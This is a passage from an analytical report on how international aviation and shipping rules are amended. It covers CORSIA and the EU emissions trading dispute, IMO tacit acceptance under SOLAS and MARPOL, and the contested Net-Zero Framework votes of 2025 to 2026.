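The United States is the largest gap on this list, because its airlines had the highest offsetting requirements in the current phase. Other governments can do little about this under Article 33, which covers airworthiness certificates and crew licences. Failing to buy carbon credits doesn't make an aircraft less safe, so a foreign regulator can't treat a missing offset law as it would treat a failure to inspect airlines.

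### The EU's differences and the dispute in 2026

China, India and Russia stayed out of CORSIA's offsetting, while the EU wanted to keep its own stricter rules. In November 2018 the EU decided that its members would file differences from the CORSIA standards, because its Emissions Trading System already covered aviation. That system makes companies hand in a permit for each tonne they emit. A flight from Paris to Berlin, for example, is international under CORSIA but falls under the trading system in EU law. The EU now applies its own system to flights within the European Economic Area and from there to the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and applies CORSIA to its members' other international routes.

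Article 38 allows both kinds of departure. A stricter national standard does little harm for most safety rules, because an aircraft that meets it also meets ICAO's standard. Two carbon charges on the same flight are harder to reconcile, because the airline may pay twice and governments may compete for the revenue or for credit for the emissions reductions.

The division of routes was temporary. EU law required the European Commission to assess by July 2026 whether CORSIA was doing enough to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement. That month the Commission proposed extending the trading system to more international flights from 2029. According to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026), the proposed area covers destinations within 5,000 km of the EU, measured from Frankfurt. Lecca (2026), in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*, reported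 ICAO's objection that the plan "would undermine the only globally harmonized measure" for these emissions. In November Saudi Arabia and Qatar opposed the extension at ICAO's Assembly, according to *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand*.

It is also uncertain whether the states that stayed out will take part when the mandatory phase begins in January 2027. ICAO (2025) told the UN climate talks that no government filed a reservation to the Assembly's 2025 resolution on CORSIA during the session. But an Assembly resolution does not oblige airlines to buy offsets, and a state can still file a difference to the annex or leave its own law unchanged. Streck and Kühme cite an estimate that the scheme would lose about 15 percent of its effect without China and about 5 percent without India.

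Airlines have not yet reached the first deadline for surrendering carbon credits. Offsetting requirements began with emissions from 2024, and the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) gives 31 January 2028 as the deadline for 2024 to 2026.

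## How the IMO replaced ratification with tacit acceptance

After the Titanic sank in 1912, governments adopted the first SOLAS convention in 1914. They replaced it in 1929, 1948 and 1960, according to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*. Updating ship safety rules therefore meant negotiating a new treaty every 12 to 19 years. The 1960 version was the IMO's first major task, and the plan was to keep it current with regular amendments instead, but none of them ever entered into force.

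### The 1960 procedure

i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960* reproduces Article IX, which set out how to amend the treaty. On the ordinary route, a government proposed a change and the Maritime Safety Committee, then a small elected body, recommended it by a two-thirds majority. The parties had at least six months to study the recommendation before IMO's Assembly voted on it, again by two thirds. A third of the parties could instead call a conference, and the parties could also amend the treaty by unanimous agreement.

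Amendments were easier to adopt than to bring into force. After adoption, two thirds of the parties had to formally accept the text, including two thirds of the governments on the committee. The amendment would enter into force twelve months after the last required acceptance.

Even before the 1974 reform, once enough governments had accepted an amendment, it would have bound every party except those that declared beforehand that they did not accept it. A government that did nothing would therefore have been bound, but while IMO was still counting acceptances, its silence had the same effect as a refusal. The reform changed how silence was treated during the count.

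The 1960 convention was also harsher on states that refused amendments. When adopting an amendment, governments could decide it was so important that every party had to accept it. A party that refused such an amendment and still hadn't accepted it a year after it entered into force would cease to be a party to the convention. No government ever faced this penalty, and the 1974 convention dropped it.

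### Seven sets of amendments that never took effect

Governments adopted seven sets of amendments to the 1960 convention.

| Year of adoption | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| 1966 | Fire safety on passenger ships |
| 1967 | Fire safety and lifesaving equipment on some tankers and cargo ships; short-range radio |
| 1968 | Navigational equipment and automatic pilots |
| 1969 | Firefighters' outfits, lifejackets and radio installations |
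| 1971 | Radio and the routeing of ships |
| 1973 (general) | Lifesaving equipment, radio watches and pilot ladders |
| 1973 (grain) | Carrying grain in bulk |

The obstacle was the number of formal acceptances an amendment needed, since few governments had any reason to oppose better lifejackets. The convention had needed only 15 acceptances to enter into force, including seven from countries with at least a million gross tons of shipping. If it had 90 parties, an amendment would need 60, four times as many.

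To bring the amendments into force, IMO's members wrote a new convention that included them and added a new amendment procedure, tacit acceptance. They adopted it on 1 November 1974, but it needed ratification by 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage and did not enter into force until 25 May 1980. The fire-safety rules of 1966 therefore became binding about fourteen years after their adoption. Even then, the new convention replaced the old one only between states that had joined both.

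Governments had to consent explicitly to tacit acceptance before they could use it, and that one round of consent took five and a half years.

### How Article VIII works

Article VIII of the 1974 convention sets out the current procedure, and i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended* gives the full text.

The IMO Assembly no longer has to vote on amendments to SOLAS. A government that wants a change sends its proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it to all IMO members and all parties to SOLAS at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. The committee is "expanded" for this purpose, so every party to SOLAS may take part, even if it is not an IMO member.

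The expanded committee adopts the amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present. The Secretary-General then sends the text to every party, and the period for objections begins. It lasts two years unless the committee sets a different period, of at least one year, when it adopts the amendment. Setting a different period also takes a two-thirds majority.

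Unless enough states object to block it, the amendment counts as accepted when the period ends and enters into force six months later. The shortest possible time from adoption to entry into force is therefore about 18 months, and the default is about 30. Proposals also circulate for six months before adoption, so it takes at least two years for a proposal to become a binding rule.

Objections block an amendment for all parties if they come from more than one third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.

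If the objections are not enough to block an amendment, it enters into force for all parties except those that have objected and not withdrawn their objections. A government that accepts the rule but needs more time can exempt itself before the amendment enters into force. The exemption can last up to a year, or longer if the committee allowed this when the amendment was adopted.

Governments can also amend the convention at a conference, which IMO must call if a third of the parties support one party's request. The same rules on acceptance apply unless the conference decides otherwise. In 1994 a conference resolved that later conferences could cut the one-year period for objections to six months in exceptional circumstances.

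Tacit acceptance covers only part of the treaty. Changes to its articles and to Chapter I of its annex still need formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and they bind only the states that accept them. Chapter I contains the general rules on surveys, certificates and the inspection of foreign ships. Governments agreed to be bound by silence on technical matters such as the thickness of a bulkhead, but kept formal acceptance for changes to their powers over one another's ships.

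This exception can delay a change by years. In 1988 governments adopted two sets of ferry-safety amendments by tacit acceptance, and each took effect 18 months later. That November they also agreed to align the timing of ship surveys under several conventions, which meant changing Chapter I. They put this change in a separate protocol that states had to ratify, and it entered into force in February 2000, more than eleven years later.

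### MARPOL and its 16-month minimum

Article 16 of the 1973 MARPOL convention contains a slightly faster version of the procedure. The Marine Environment Protection Committee adopts a change to an annex by two thirds of the parties present and voting. It then sets an objection period of at least ten months, and the change enters into force six months after that period ends, for a minimum of 16 months in total.

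The table compares the four procedures.

| | SOLAS 1960 | SOLAS 1974, technical chapters | SOLAS 1974, articles and Chapter I | MARPOL annexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as acceptance | Formal acceptance by two thirds of parties, including two thirds of the committee's members | Silence for two years, or a different period of at least one | Formal acceptance by two thirds of parties | Silence for at least ten months |
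| Further wait | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Shortest time after adoption | No fixed date | 18 months | No fixed date | 16 months |
| Collective block | None needed: acceptances simply fall short | More than one third of parties, or half of world tonnage | None needed: acceptances simply fall short | At least one third of parties, or half of world tonnage |
| Who is bound | All except states that refuse in time | All except objectors | Only states that accept | All except objectors and states that require their own express approval |

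MARPOL gives a cautious government two further protections. A party can notify IMO that an amendment to an annex will not bind it without its express approval, which lets the government wait for its parliament without objecting to the amendment. The committee can also decide, when it adopts an amendment to an annex, to require explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, together representing at least half of world tonnage. Tacit acceptance is therefore only the default for annexes, and in 2025 some governments tried to have explicit acceptance required for the Net-Zero Framework.

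### How many governments it takes to block a rule

SOLAS has at least 167 parties and MARPOL at least 158, according to *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* (Abashidze, 2025). Stopping an amendment by number takes objections from one third of the parties, which means at least 56 governments for SOLAS and 53 for MARPOL. If states join a MARPOL annex separately, only those bound by that annex count.

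If every party attends and votes, the numerical block adds almost nothing, because adopting a SOLAS amendment would take 112 of the 167 votes. That leaves at most 55 against, one short of the 56 needed to block it later. The block matters when many governments miss the vote, abstain or change their minds. The rules require only 56 parties to be present. If just those 56 voted, 38 could adopt an amendment for the other 129, which could then respond during the period for objections.

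Blocking an amendment by tonnage takes far fewer governments. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, and it counts towards the state where the ship is registered, wherever the owner is based. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries, with roughly 45 percent of the world fleet between them. China, including ships registered in Hong Kong, has more than a tenth. These four could block an amendment that every other government supported, whereas at ICAO a majority of all member states must disapprove a standard to block it.

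A country can have a large ship registry without having a large shipping industry. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies. As Abashidze explains, no treaty effectively defines the link, and an international tribunal has held that other states may not refuse to recognise a ship's nationality because the link is missing. Shipowners can therefore choose a registry much as they choose an insurer. Liberia's registry, for example, is run by a company, LISCR, that has an office in Dulles, Virginia.

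The tonnage test was meant to prevent states with few ships from imposing costs on states with many. Because of open registries, much of the tonnage it counts is now registered with governments that earn fees from foreign shipowners. These governments have a commercial reason to resist costly rules, but a stronger one to make sure foreign ports keep admitting their ships.

### Speed since 1974

i-law's list of amendments to the 1974 convention has 58 entries adopted from 1981 to 2018, all with dates of entry into force. A few packages appear twice because parts of them took effect on different dates. Even with these duplicates, the record contrasts clearly with the seven failed sets of amendments from the 1960s and 1970s.

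IMO says amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, and the list broadly supports this. Of the 36 entries that give a month of adoption, 26 took effect within about 25 months. The other ten took between two and a half and just over four years. None took less than 18 months.

| Amendments | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry doors and emergency lighting | April 1988 | 22 October 1989 | 18 months |
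| Further ferry-safety rules | October 1988 | 29 April 1990 | 18 months |
| Safety management by shipping companies (new Chapter IX) | May 1994 | 1 July 1998 | 4 years |
| Ferry safety after the sinking of the Estonia | November 1995 | 1 July 1997 | 19 months |
| Ship and port security | December 2002 | 1 July 2004 | 19 months |
| May 2016 package | May 2016 | 1 January 2020 | 3½ years |

The two 1988 sets of amendments followed the loss of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The first set required indicators on the bridge showing whether the doors were shut, better monitoring of the vehicle deck, and emergency lighting. Governments agreed on these rules about 13 months after the accident, and they took effect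 18 months later.

The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 followed a similar timetable. A conference in December 2002 adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, which requires ships and ports to assess threats, draw up security plans and appoint security officers. The code became binding on 1 July 2004, almost three years after the attacks. In both cases the wait was longer than the negotiations. Tacit acceptance gave governments and shipyards a firm date, but even in an emergency, rules took more than a year to become binding.

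Governments chose the longer waits when they adopted the amendments. The committee or a conference can set a later date when companies need time to prepare. A conference did so in 1994 for Chapter IX, which required shipping companies to set up formal safety management systems.

Some ships may not meet a rule even after it enters into force. Under Article VIII, an amendment on ship structure applies only to ships whose construction starts on or after the date it enters into force, unless it expressly covers older ships. Merchant ships commonly sail for 25 years or more, so a better hull design can take decades to spread through the fleet. New equipment and operating rules can reach existing ships much sooner.

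Tacit acceptance also can't give regulators knowledge they lack. In May 2026, the IMO adopted a voluntary code for autonomous ships, including ships controlled from shore. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) reports that governments will gather experience with the code until 2030 and then prepare a binding version to enter into force in 2032. The legally required minimum time would take up only about two of those six years.

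### How often states object

Formal objections to SOLAS amendments appear to be rare. Notes to the i-law list record one, made by the United Kingdom on 7 December 1993. It objected to amendments to Chapter II-1, on ship construction, that governments had adopted in April 1992. The amendments still entered into force on 1 October 1994.

The notes also show that another 1992 package took effect for Egypt on 1 October 1995, a year later than for others, and that Panama had until 1 January 1997 to apply one regulation that took effect elsewhere a year earlier. Both delays match the one-year exemption that Article VIII allows.

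This record probably makes the procedure look smoother than it is. The list covers only amendments that became part of the convention, so it would omit any that were blocked. Governments can also weaken a proposal at several points before adoption, and a committee that expects an amendment to be blocked has good reason to compromise. The small number of objections may therefore mean that most of the bargaining took place before adoption.

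A dispute in 2026 could test the tonnage block. Large ships regularly report their positions through a satellite system called Long-Range Identification and Tracking. Governments pay for the data, and their fees fund the system's two main data centres. In May the Maritime Safety Committee approved SOLAS amendments that would give coastal states free access to basic reports from ships within 1,000 nautical miles of their coasts. Supporters argued that the fees discouraged governments from using the data for rescue and security work.

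Several governments formally reserved their positions, and the Nautical Institute warned that the amendments might therefore fail the tonnage test. According to Crew Mirror's *IMO Greenlights SOLAS Updates to Boost Ship Tracking and Safety* (2026), the amendments were due for adoption at the committee's session in December 2026. A government that reserves its position in committee hasn't yet objected under Article VIII and can still let the deadline pass without objecting. But the proposal changes who pays for a shared service, and its opponents may have enough tonnage to block it.

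### Why objecting gains a state little

If a government could exempt its ships from a safety rule by sending one letter, owners seeking lower costs would have a reason to register in that country. Other registries would then have to object too or lose business. The power of ports over foreign ships is the main defence against this.

IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. A ship carries certificates showing that it meets them, and foreign ports normally accept these certificates as proof. According to IMO, if inspectors have clear grounds to believe that a ship or its equipment does not match its certificate, SOLAS requires them to keep the ship in port until it can sail without endangering the people on board.

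Under Article VIII of SOLAS, if a government objects to an amendment, other governments need not recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. If a state objects to a new rule on fire pumps, for example, foreign ports can refuse to rely on its ships' certificates for the pumps but may still accept their radio certificates. A state that needs another year can use the temporary exemption instead, and other governments must then go on recognising its certificates.

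France rejected this penalty when it approved the convention. Its reservation said that it would not recognise any use of the clause against French ships, because the clause was contrary to international law. The French position has some logic, since the treaty grants a right to object and then allows others to penalise its use. The counterargument is that recognising a certificate is a benefit of the treaty, and a state that leaves part of the bargain can't expect the others to keep giving it the matching benefit. The penalty is also limited to the subject of the objection.

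MARPOL achieves a similar result in a different way. Under Article 16, a party that has declined an amendment to an annex is treated as a non-party for that amendment. Article 5 requires parties to apply the convention to ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure "no more favourable treatment". An objector's ships can therefore face the new rule in any port whose government has accepted it. A 1978 protocol to SOLAS applies the same principle to ships from states outside that treaty.

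An objecting government would still be free to leave the rule out of its own law and not punish its shipowners for breaking it, and its ships could ignore the rule on voyages between countries that had also objected. This freedom matters little for most international shipping. A container ship that calls at Singapore, Rotterdam and Los Angeles has to satisfy all three ports, and its owner gains nothing from its flag state's leniency if any of them detains the ship.

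States may also have duties under the law of the sea. Article 94 of UNCLOS requires them to follow generally accepted international rules on safety at sea. Abashidze counts seven IMO conventions, including SOLAS and MARPOL, among these rules, and argues that many of their provisions have become customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaties. The argument is convincing for long-settled rules that cover 99 percent of world tonnage, but weaker for a new amendment, because it is hard to call a rule generally accepted when a state has just rejected it under a procedure that allows rejection.

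Governments also watch how well states supervise their own fleets. IMO audits its members on this under a scheme that was voluntary at first and became mandatory in 2016. The EU takes a flag state's record into account in its system for inspecting ships, so ships from a registry with a poor reputation can be delayed in port.

This works best for things an inspector can check, such as a missing lifeboat or an out-of-date certificate. It also depends on most of the important ports accepting the rule. If governments with large ports objected, their ships could trade between those ports under the old standard, and the ports that had accepted the rule would have to decide how much traffic to turn away.

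### Small administrations and the four-year cycle

Under tacit acceptance, a government that doesn't want to be bound by an amendment must object before the deadline. To decide whether to object, it has to read each amendment, work out what it would cost and consult shipowners. According to Abashidze, critics argue that this burden falls hardest on states with limited administrative capacity, which may become bound by a rule against their interests because nobody objected in time.

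The procedure does give small administrations some protection. They receive proposals six months before the committee considers them and then have at least a year to object under SOLAS. They can also take an extra year before applying an amendment. ICAO's members usually have about four months to register disapproval. But more time for each amendment helps less when amendments are frequent. From 2006 to 2015, new SOLAS rules took effect on 16 dates, according to the i-law list, and each date could require new legislation, new instructions to surveyors and new certificates.

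IMO responded in 2014, when the Maritime Safety Committee agreed that SOLAS amendments should normally enter into force once every four years, with exceptions for urgent matters. As a result, the listed packages adopted in May 2016, November 2016, June 2017 and May 2018 all took effect on 1 January 2020. Amendments the committee adopted in May 2026 will enter into force on 1 January 2028, according to LISCR's *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026).

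The cycle gives governments and shipyards fewer dates to prepare for, but it sacrifices some of the speed that tacit acceptance was designed to provide. A rule adopted just before a cycle's cut-off enters into force about 18 months later, while one adopted early in the cycle may take more than three years. The May 2016 package took twice as long to enter into force as the 1988 ferry rules, although the legal minimum had not changed.

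A small ministry still has to study every amendment before the deadline for objections, even if the cycle lets it write them into national law together.

Exceptions to the four-year cycle have also reduced the relief it provides. IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* describes amendments to several treaties that took effect halfway between the cycle's dates of 2024 and 2028. The changes included a duty to report containers lost at sea and compulsory training for seafarers on preventing bullying and harassment.

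## The Net-Zero Framework: a contested rule under tacit acceptance, 2025 to 2026

IMO members have used tacit acceptance for decades to update rules on equipment, ship design and operations. In 2025 they tried to use it to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The proposal, the Net-Zero Framework, won a preliminary vote by a wide margin, but by December 2026 governments had twice postponed the vote on adopting it.

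### What ships would have to do

The framework would add a chapter to MARPOL's Annex VI, on air pollution. It would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 percent of international shipping's emissions, according to IMO. Each ship would report every year how much greenhouse gas its fuel causes per unit of energy, from the fuel's production through its use on board. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, gives the targets and prices. The lower target would start at 4 percent below the level of ordinary marine fuel in 2028 and reach 30 percent below it in 2035, while the upper target would rise from 17 to 43 percent. Ships would pay $380 for each tonne emitted above the level set by the lower target and $100 for each tonne between the two levels. For every 100 tonnes emitted in 2028, a ship burning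 ordinary fuel would owe $380 on each of four tonnes and $100 on each of another 13, a total of $2,820, or about $28 per tonne emitted. It could instead cover the four tonnes with credits bought from cleaner ships. The payments, expected to total $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first, would go into a fund to reward ships that use very clean fuels and help poorer countries with the transition.

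ICAO made offsetting under CORSIA voluntary at first, but the framework would apply to ships of every flag from the start.

### Approval in April 2025

The Marine Environment Protection Committee normally approves a draft MARPOL amendment at one session and adopts it at a later one, after IMO has circulated it to governments.

At the April 2025 session, more than 60 governments wanted a levy on every tonne of emissions, while another group, including China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, preferred tradable credits and no levy. The compromise developed from Singapore's proposal to combine credits with two levels of targets. The United States withdrew its delegation partway through the week and urged other countries to do the same.

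On 11 April Saudi Arabia called for a vote, and the draft passed by 63 votes to 16. The EU, China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates voted against. CIMAC (2025), an engine industry association, counts 103 participating states, which leaves 24 abstentions, although Gabbatiss gives 25. Some Pacific island states abstained because they wanted a stronger measure.

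The 63 votes were 80 percent of those cast, well above the two thirds needed for adoption. But abstentions do not count towards the two thirds, so the margin depended on what the abstaining states did next. With 63 votes in favour, 32 against would have defeated the framework, and the opposition could have reached that number by winning over 16 of the 24 abstaining states. The shipowners' association BIMCO called support at this stage "less than impressive" in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025).

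### The adjournment in October 2025

The committee held an extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia tried to stall it, first by challenging the agenda. On 15 October the United States asked for explicit acceptance. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the talks stopped on 16 October for a consultation requested by the US delegation.

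Delegates were due to vote on the Friday, first on the acceptance procedure and then on the framework. Singapore said IMO needed more time, and Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. Brazil objected that adjourning amounted to rejecting the measures, because governments would have to revise every date in the text.

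The adjournment was easier to win than a vote on adoption. It needed a simple majority of the votes cast, or 54 out of 106, while adoption needed two thirds. Only parties to Annex VI could vote on adoption. There are 108 of them, according to IMO, but 127 delegations voted or abstained on the adjournment, so at least 19 delegations could vote on postponing the framework but not on adopting it.

Turnout rose from 103 states in April to 127 in October, probably in part because more states could vote in October. Bureau Veritas' *Marine Environment Protection Committee 83rd Session (MEPC 83) Summary Report* indicates that only parties with voting rights took part in April. CIMAC instead took the increase as a sign that each side had mobilised more countries.

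Several governments had changed position, however. China, India and Kenya had voted for the framework in April and now voted to postpone it. Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus had also supported it and now abstained. Greece and Cyprus, both major shipowning countries, broke with the rest of the EU by abstaining.

The adjournment also delayed three amendments that hardly anyone opposed, because the committee had put them in the same revised text of Annex VI. One would limit air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic, another covered engines that can run in more than one mode, and the third covered the system for collecting data on ships' fuel use. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments and expected governments to bring them back separately. According to Professional Mariner's *IMO panel 'back on track' on global shipping emissions*, the committee adopted the north-east Atlantic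 measures at its next regular session, about six months later than planned.

### The proposal to require explicit acceptance

On 15 October the United States, with Saudi Arabia's support, asked the committee to use its power to require explicit acceptance of the framework (Lloyd's List, *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*). If the committee had agreed, the framework would have entered into force only after 72 of the 108 parties to Annex VI, with at least half of world tonnage, had accepted it in writing.

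Switching to explicit acceptance would have undermined the dates in the text. The drafters had assumed tacit acceptance, which takes at least 16 months. Adoption in October 2025 would have allowed entry into force in March 2027, in time for the targets to apply from 1 January 2028. With explicit acceptance, nobody could have predicted when the rules would begin. If the last acceptance needed had arrived in 2030, the text would still have named 2028 as the first year. BIMCO warned that some requirements might therefore be retroactive by the time they became binding.

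The committee did not vote on the proposal. Its chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, said that most delegations favoured the usual procedure and referred the question to a drafting group. The group wrote both options into the text, according to LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025). Delegates were close to voting on them when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and the session ended before the full committee had reviewed the group's report. BIMCO took some comfort from the lack of a decision because it meant that no precedent had been set. The extraordinary session did not resume in 2026, so it has still not settled the question.

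Supporters of explicit acceptance argued that the framework was too divisive and costly for the usual procedure. The United States accused the other side of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal". While the text was still in draft, some governments had complained that a charge went beyond MARPOL's scope. Even BIMCO, which wanted to keep tacit acceptance, acknowledged that the framework was unlike anything normally found in the convention.

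This position is strong because of what governments agreed to when they joined MARPOL. They accepted that changes to its technical annexes could bind them if they stayed silent. It is harder to argue that they also agreed in advance that their silence could commit their shipowners to paying billions of dollars into an international fund. A government could still insist on giving its express approval first, but this would give little protection here, because its shipowners might have to pay in foreign ports anyway.

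IMO denies that the framework is a global carbon tax. Ships would pay only for emissions above the limits, and the money would go to a dedicated fund instead of national treasuries. These features distinguish the charge from most taxes, but they don't show that silence is an adequate way to consent to it. IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could include an economic measure in MARPOL. That advice dealt with the treaty's scope, so the committee could still decide that such a measure required explicit acceptance.

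Defenders of tacit acceptance were concerned about later rules as well as this one. Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and EU states led the calls to keep it, and India called the existing system crucial. They pointed out that it had been used for more than fifty years and said changing it could hamper future rulemaking. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, warned that explicit acceptance could bring uncertainty lasting "years or decades", during which companies would put off investing in cleaner ships. The fate of the SOLAS amendments of the 1960s and 1970s lends this warning some support.

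Using explicit acceptance once, for an unusual charge, would have left tacit acceptance in place for rules on sewage or engine exhausts. But opponents of any later rule could then have made the same request days before its adoption, and shipyards and fuel suppliers could no longer have relied on the published dates. The timing of the US proposal increased this risk. Governments had had the approved draft for six months, and supporters of the framework said that nobody had questioned the procedure until that Wednesday. If the United States had raised the issue before April, the drafters could have counted the deadlines from entry into force instead of setting them in calendar years.

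Support for tacit acceptance was also broader than support for the framework. Kenya and India defended the procedure on Wednesday, then voted for the adjournment on Friday.

### Pressure on delegations

The United States had campaigned against the framework for months. In a joint statement on 12 August, published by the US Department of Energy (2025), four cabinet secretaries said the country would not accept an environmental agreement that burdened it unfairly. On 10 October, four days before the session, two of them threatened sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions for ships' crews against governments that backed the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025). President Trump attacked the framework on social media the day before the planned vote, and reports of bullying spread during the week.

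IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, would not say whether outside pressure had decided the result. He told reporters that member states had the right to express their opinions and negotiate with one another, Riviera reported.

The pressure continued in 2026. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the measures.

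Nobody has shown how many votes these threats changed. Some governments also had other reasons to hesitate, such as the cost of cleaner fuels and doubts about their supply. But the threats were credible because shipping companies depend on access to large ports. That dependence normally discourages states from objecting to IMO rules, but in 2025 the United States used it to discourage them from supporting one.

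### Negotiations in 2026

The committee's next regular session ran from 27 April to 1 May 2026. Nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). The United States cited a "clear lack of consensus" in a submission quoted in ENGINE's *MEPC 84 US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework*. It backed a separate paper in which eight states, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, said the text did not reflect many governments' core concerns.

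The committee set up a working group to meet on 1–4 September and 23–27 November. SWZ|Maritime's *IMO MEPC works towards consensus on Net Zero Framework* (2026) reports that governments could submit new changes to the approved draft. The extraordinary session was to resume on 4 December if the regular session that week confirmed it. gCaptain judged that the framework had survived as the only agreed basis for talks, but the invitation to propose changes had reopened its contents.

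At the September meeting, observers counted 38 countries that spoke for keeping the emissions price and the fund, and 17 that spoke against. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, interpreted this as substantial support. If only those 55 countries had voted on adoption, the 38 would have made up 69 percent of the vote, just over two thirds.

Governments also disagreed about how to change or replace the text. Liberia wanted to tie the targets to the supply and price of cleaner fuels and replace most of the fund with credits that ships could trade. Brazil wanted easier targets in the early years, while Tuvalu wanted tougher ones. China asked for more recognition of wind propulsion, solar power and electricity supplied from shore.

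The November meeting ended without an agreed text. Japan and Singapore had led informal talks and produced a summary, but some governments objected to giving it formal status. Most states that spoke still supported the design approved in April 2025, according to University College London researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But support had grown for letting shipowners contribute directly to projects instead of paying into a fund. Several delegations now argued that Annex VI could not include mandatory contributions.

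When the regular session opened on 30 November, IMO extended it to 4 December, the day set aside for the extraordinary session. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), this ruled out adoption because IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption at the extraordinary session, and the regular session could only negotiate.

The week ended with a three-page outline for a new legal text. The table compares it with the approved framework, using details from Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) and Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

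| | Framework approved in April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel targets | Two sets, with percentages for 2028 to 2035 | One set that later splits into two; no percentages and no date for the split |
| Options for a ship that misses a target | Use credits or pay into the fund, depending on the target | May also include investing in projects that cut shipping emissions |
| Entry into force | 2027 | 2029 |
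| First year of compliance | 2028 | 2030 |

The investment option came from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Shipowners could earn a return on their investments, so a company might profit from missing its target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would probably go to commercially attractive projects and that small island states would be the last to benefit.

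Dominguez called the outline "tangible progress" but told delegates that it was "not agreed text". Negotiators will work from it in 2027 instead of returning to the approved framework. The working group will meet again before the committee's one-day session on 8 April, and the committee's regular autumn session runs from 11 to 14 October. The Maritime Executive reports that the extraordinary session could resume the following week. If governments adopted the rules then, the 16-month minimum would end in February 2029, and another delay would make the outline's dates hard to meet.

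Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes until the next session. In contrast, the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries supported the core design, including two levels of targets and a fund, and that a handful of others caused the delay.

Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote. Gao reports him saying that governments were looking for a compromise, and that a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write guidelines, apply the rules and set up verification and certification systems. This argument applies more strongly to the framework than it would to a rule on lifeboats, because governments would still have to agree on how to certify fuels and spend the fund's money, and a resentful minority could obstruct that work for years. But waiting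 for unity gives a minority much of the power that a two-thirds rule is supposed to deny it. It also rewards governments for holding out, as the December outline already shows.

### Why the fight took place before adoption

Under tacit acceptance, the framework's opponents could have stopped it after adoption only with objections from 36 of Annex VI's 108 parties or from states with half of world tonnage. They therefore had good reason to stop it before adoption. They asked for explicit acceptance to regain the power to block it later by withholding ratification. When most delegations resisted, they sought an adjournment, which took a single vote.

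Opponents might still have blocked the framework after adoption. Liberia, which has one of the three largest registries, opposed it in 2025, and other large flag states had joined the opposition by the end of 2026. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) gives the risk of a later objection by tonnage as one reason supporters could not be confident of a decisive enough win.

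A simpler explanation for the framework's failure is that it never had a secure two-thirds majority. Only 49 delegations voted to continue the session in October 2025. If no others were prepared to vote for adoption, 25 votes against would have defeated the framework. The Maritime Executive wrote that there was a strong possibility it would have lost. Offshore Energy (2025) reported that a clear majority supported adoption, but that majority may still have been less than two thirds.

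The vote to adjourn is an imperfect guide to support for the framework, because some governments that wanted more time might have supported it if they had had to choose. Most opponents seemed keener to kill the framework than to improve it, and a defeat on adoption would have damaged it more than a year's delay. Their decision to move to adjourn instead also suggests that they were unsure they had the votes to defeat it.

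The lack of a secure majority best explains why the framework stalled, and tacit acceptance helps explain why it stalled at adoption. Explicit acceptance would probably not have saved it, because 72 governments would then have had to formally accept it. That is nine more than voted for it in April 2025, before the US campaign reached its height.

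## The International Health Regulations and the eleven states that rejected their 2024 amendments

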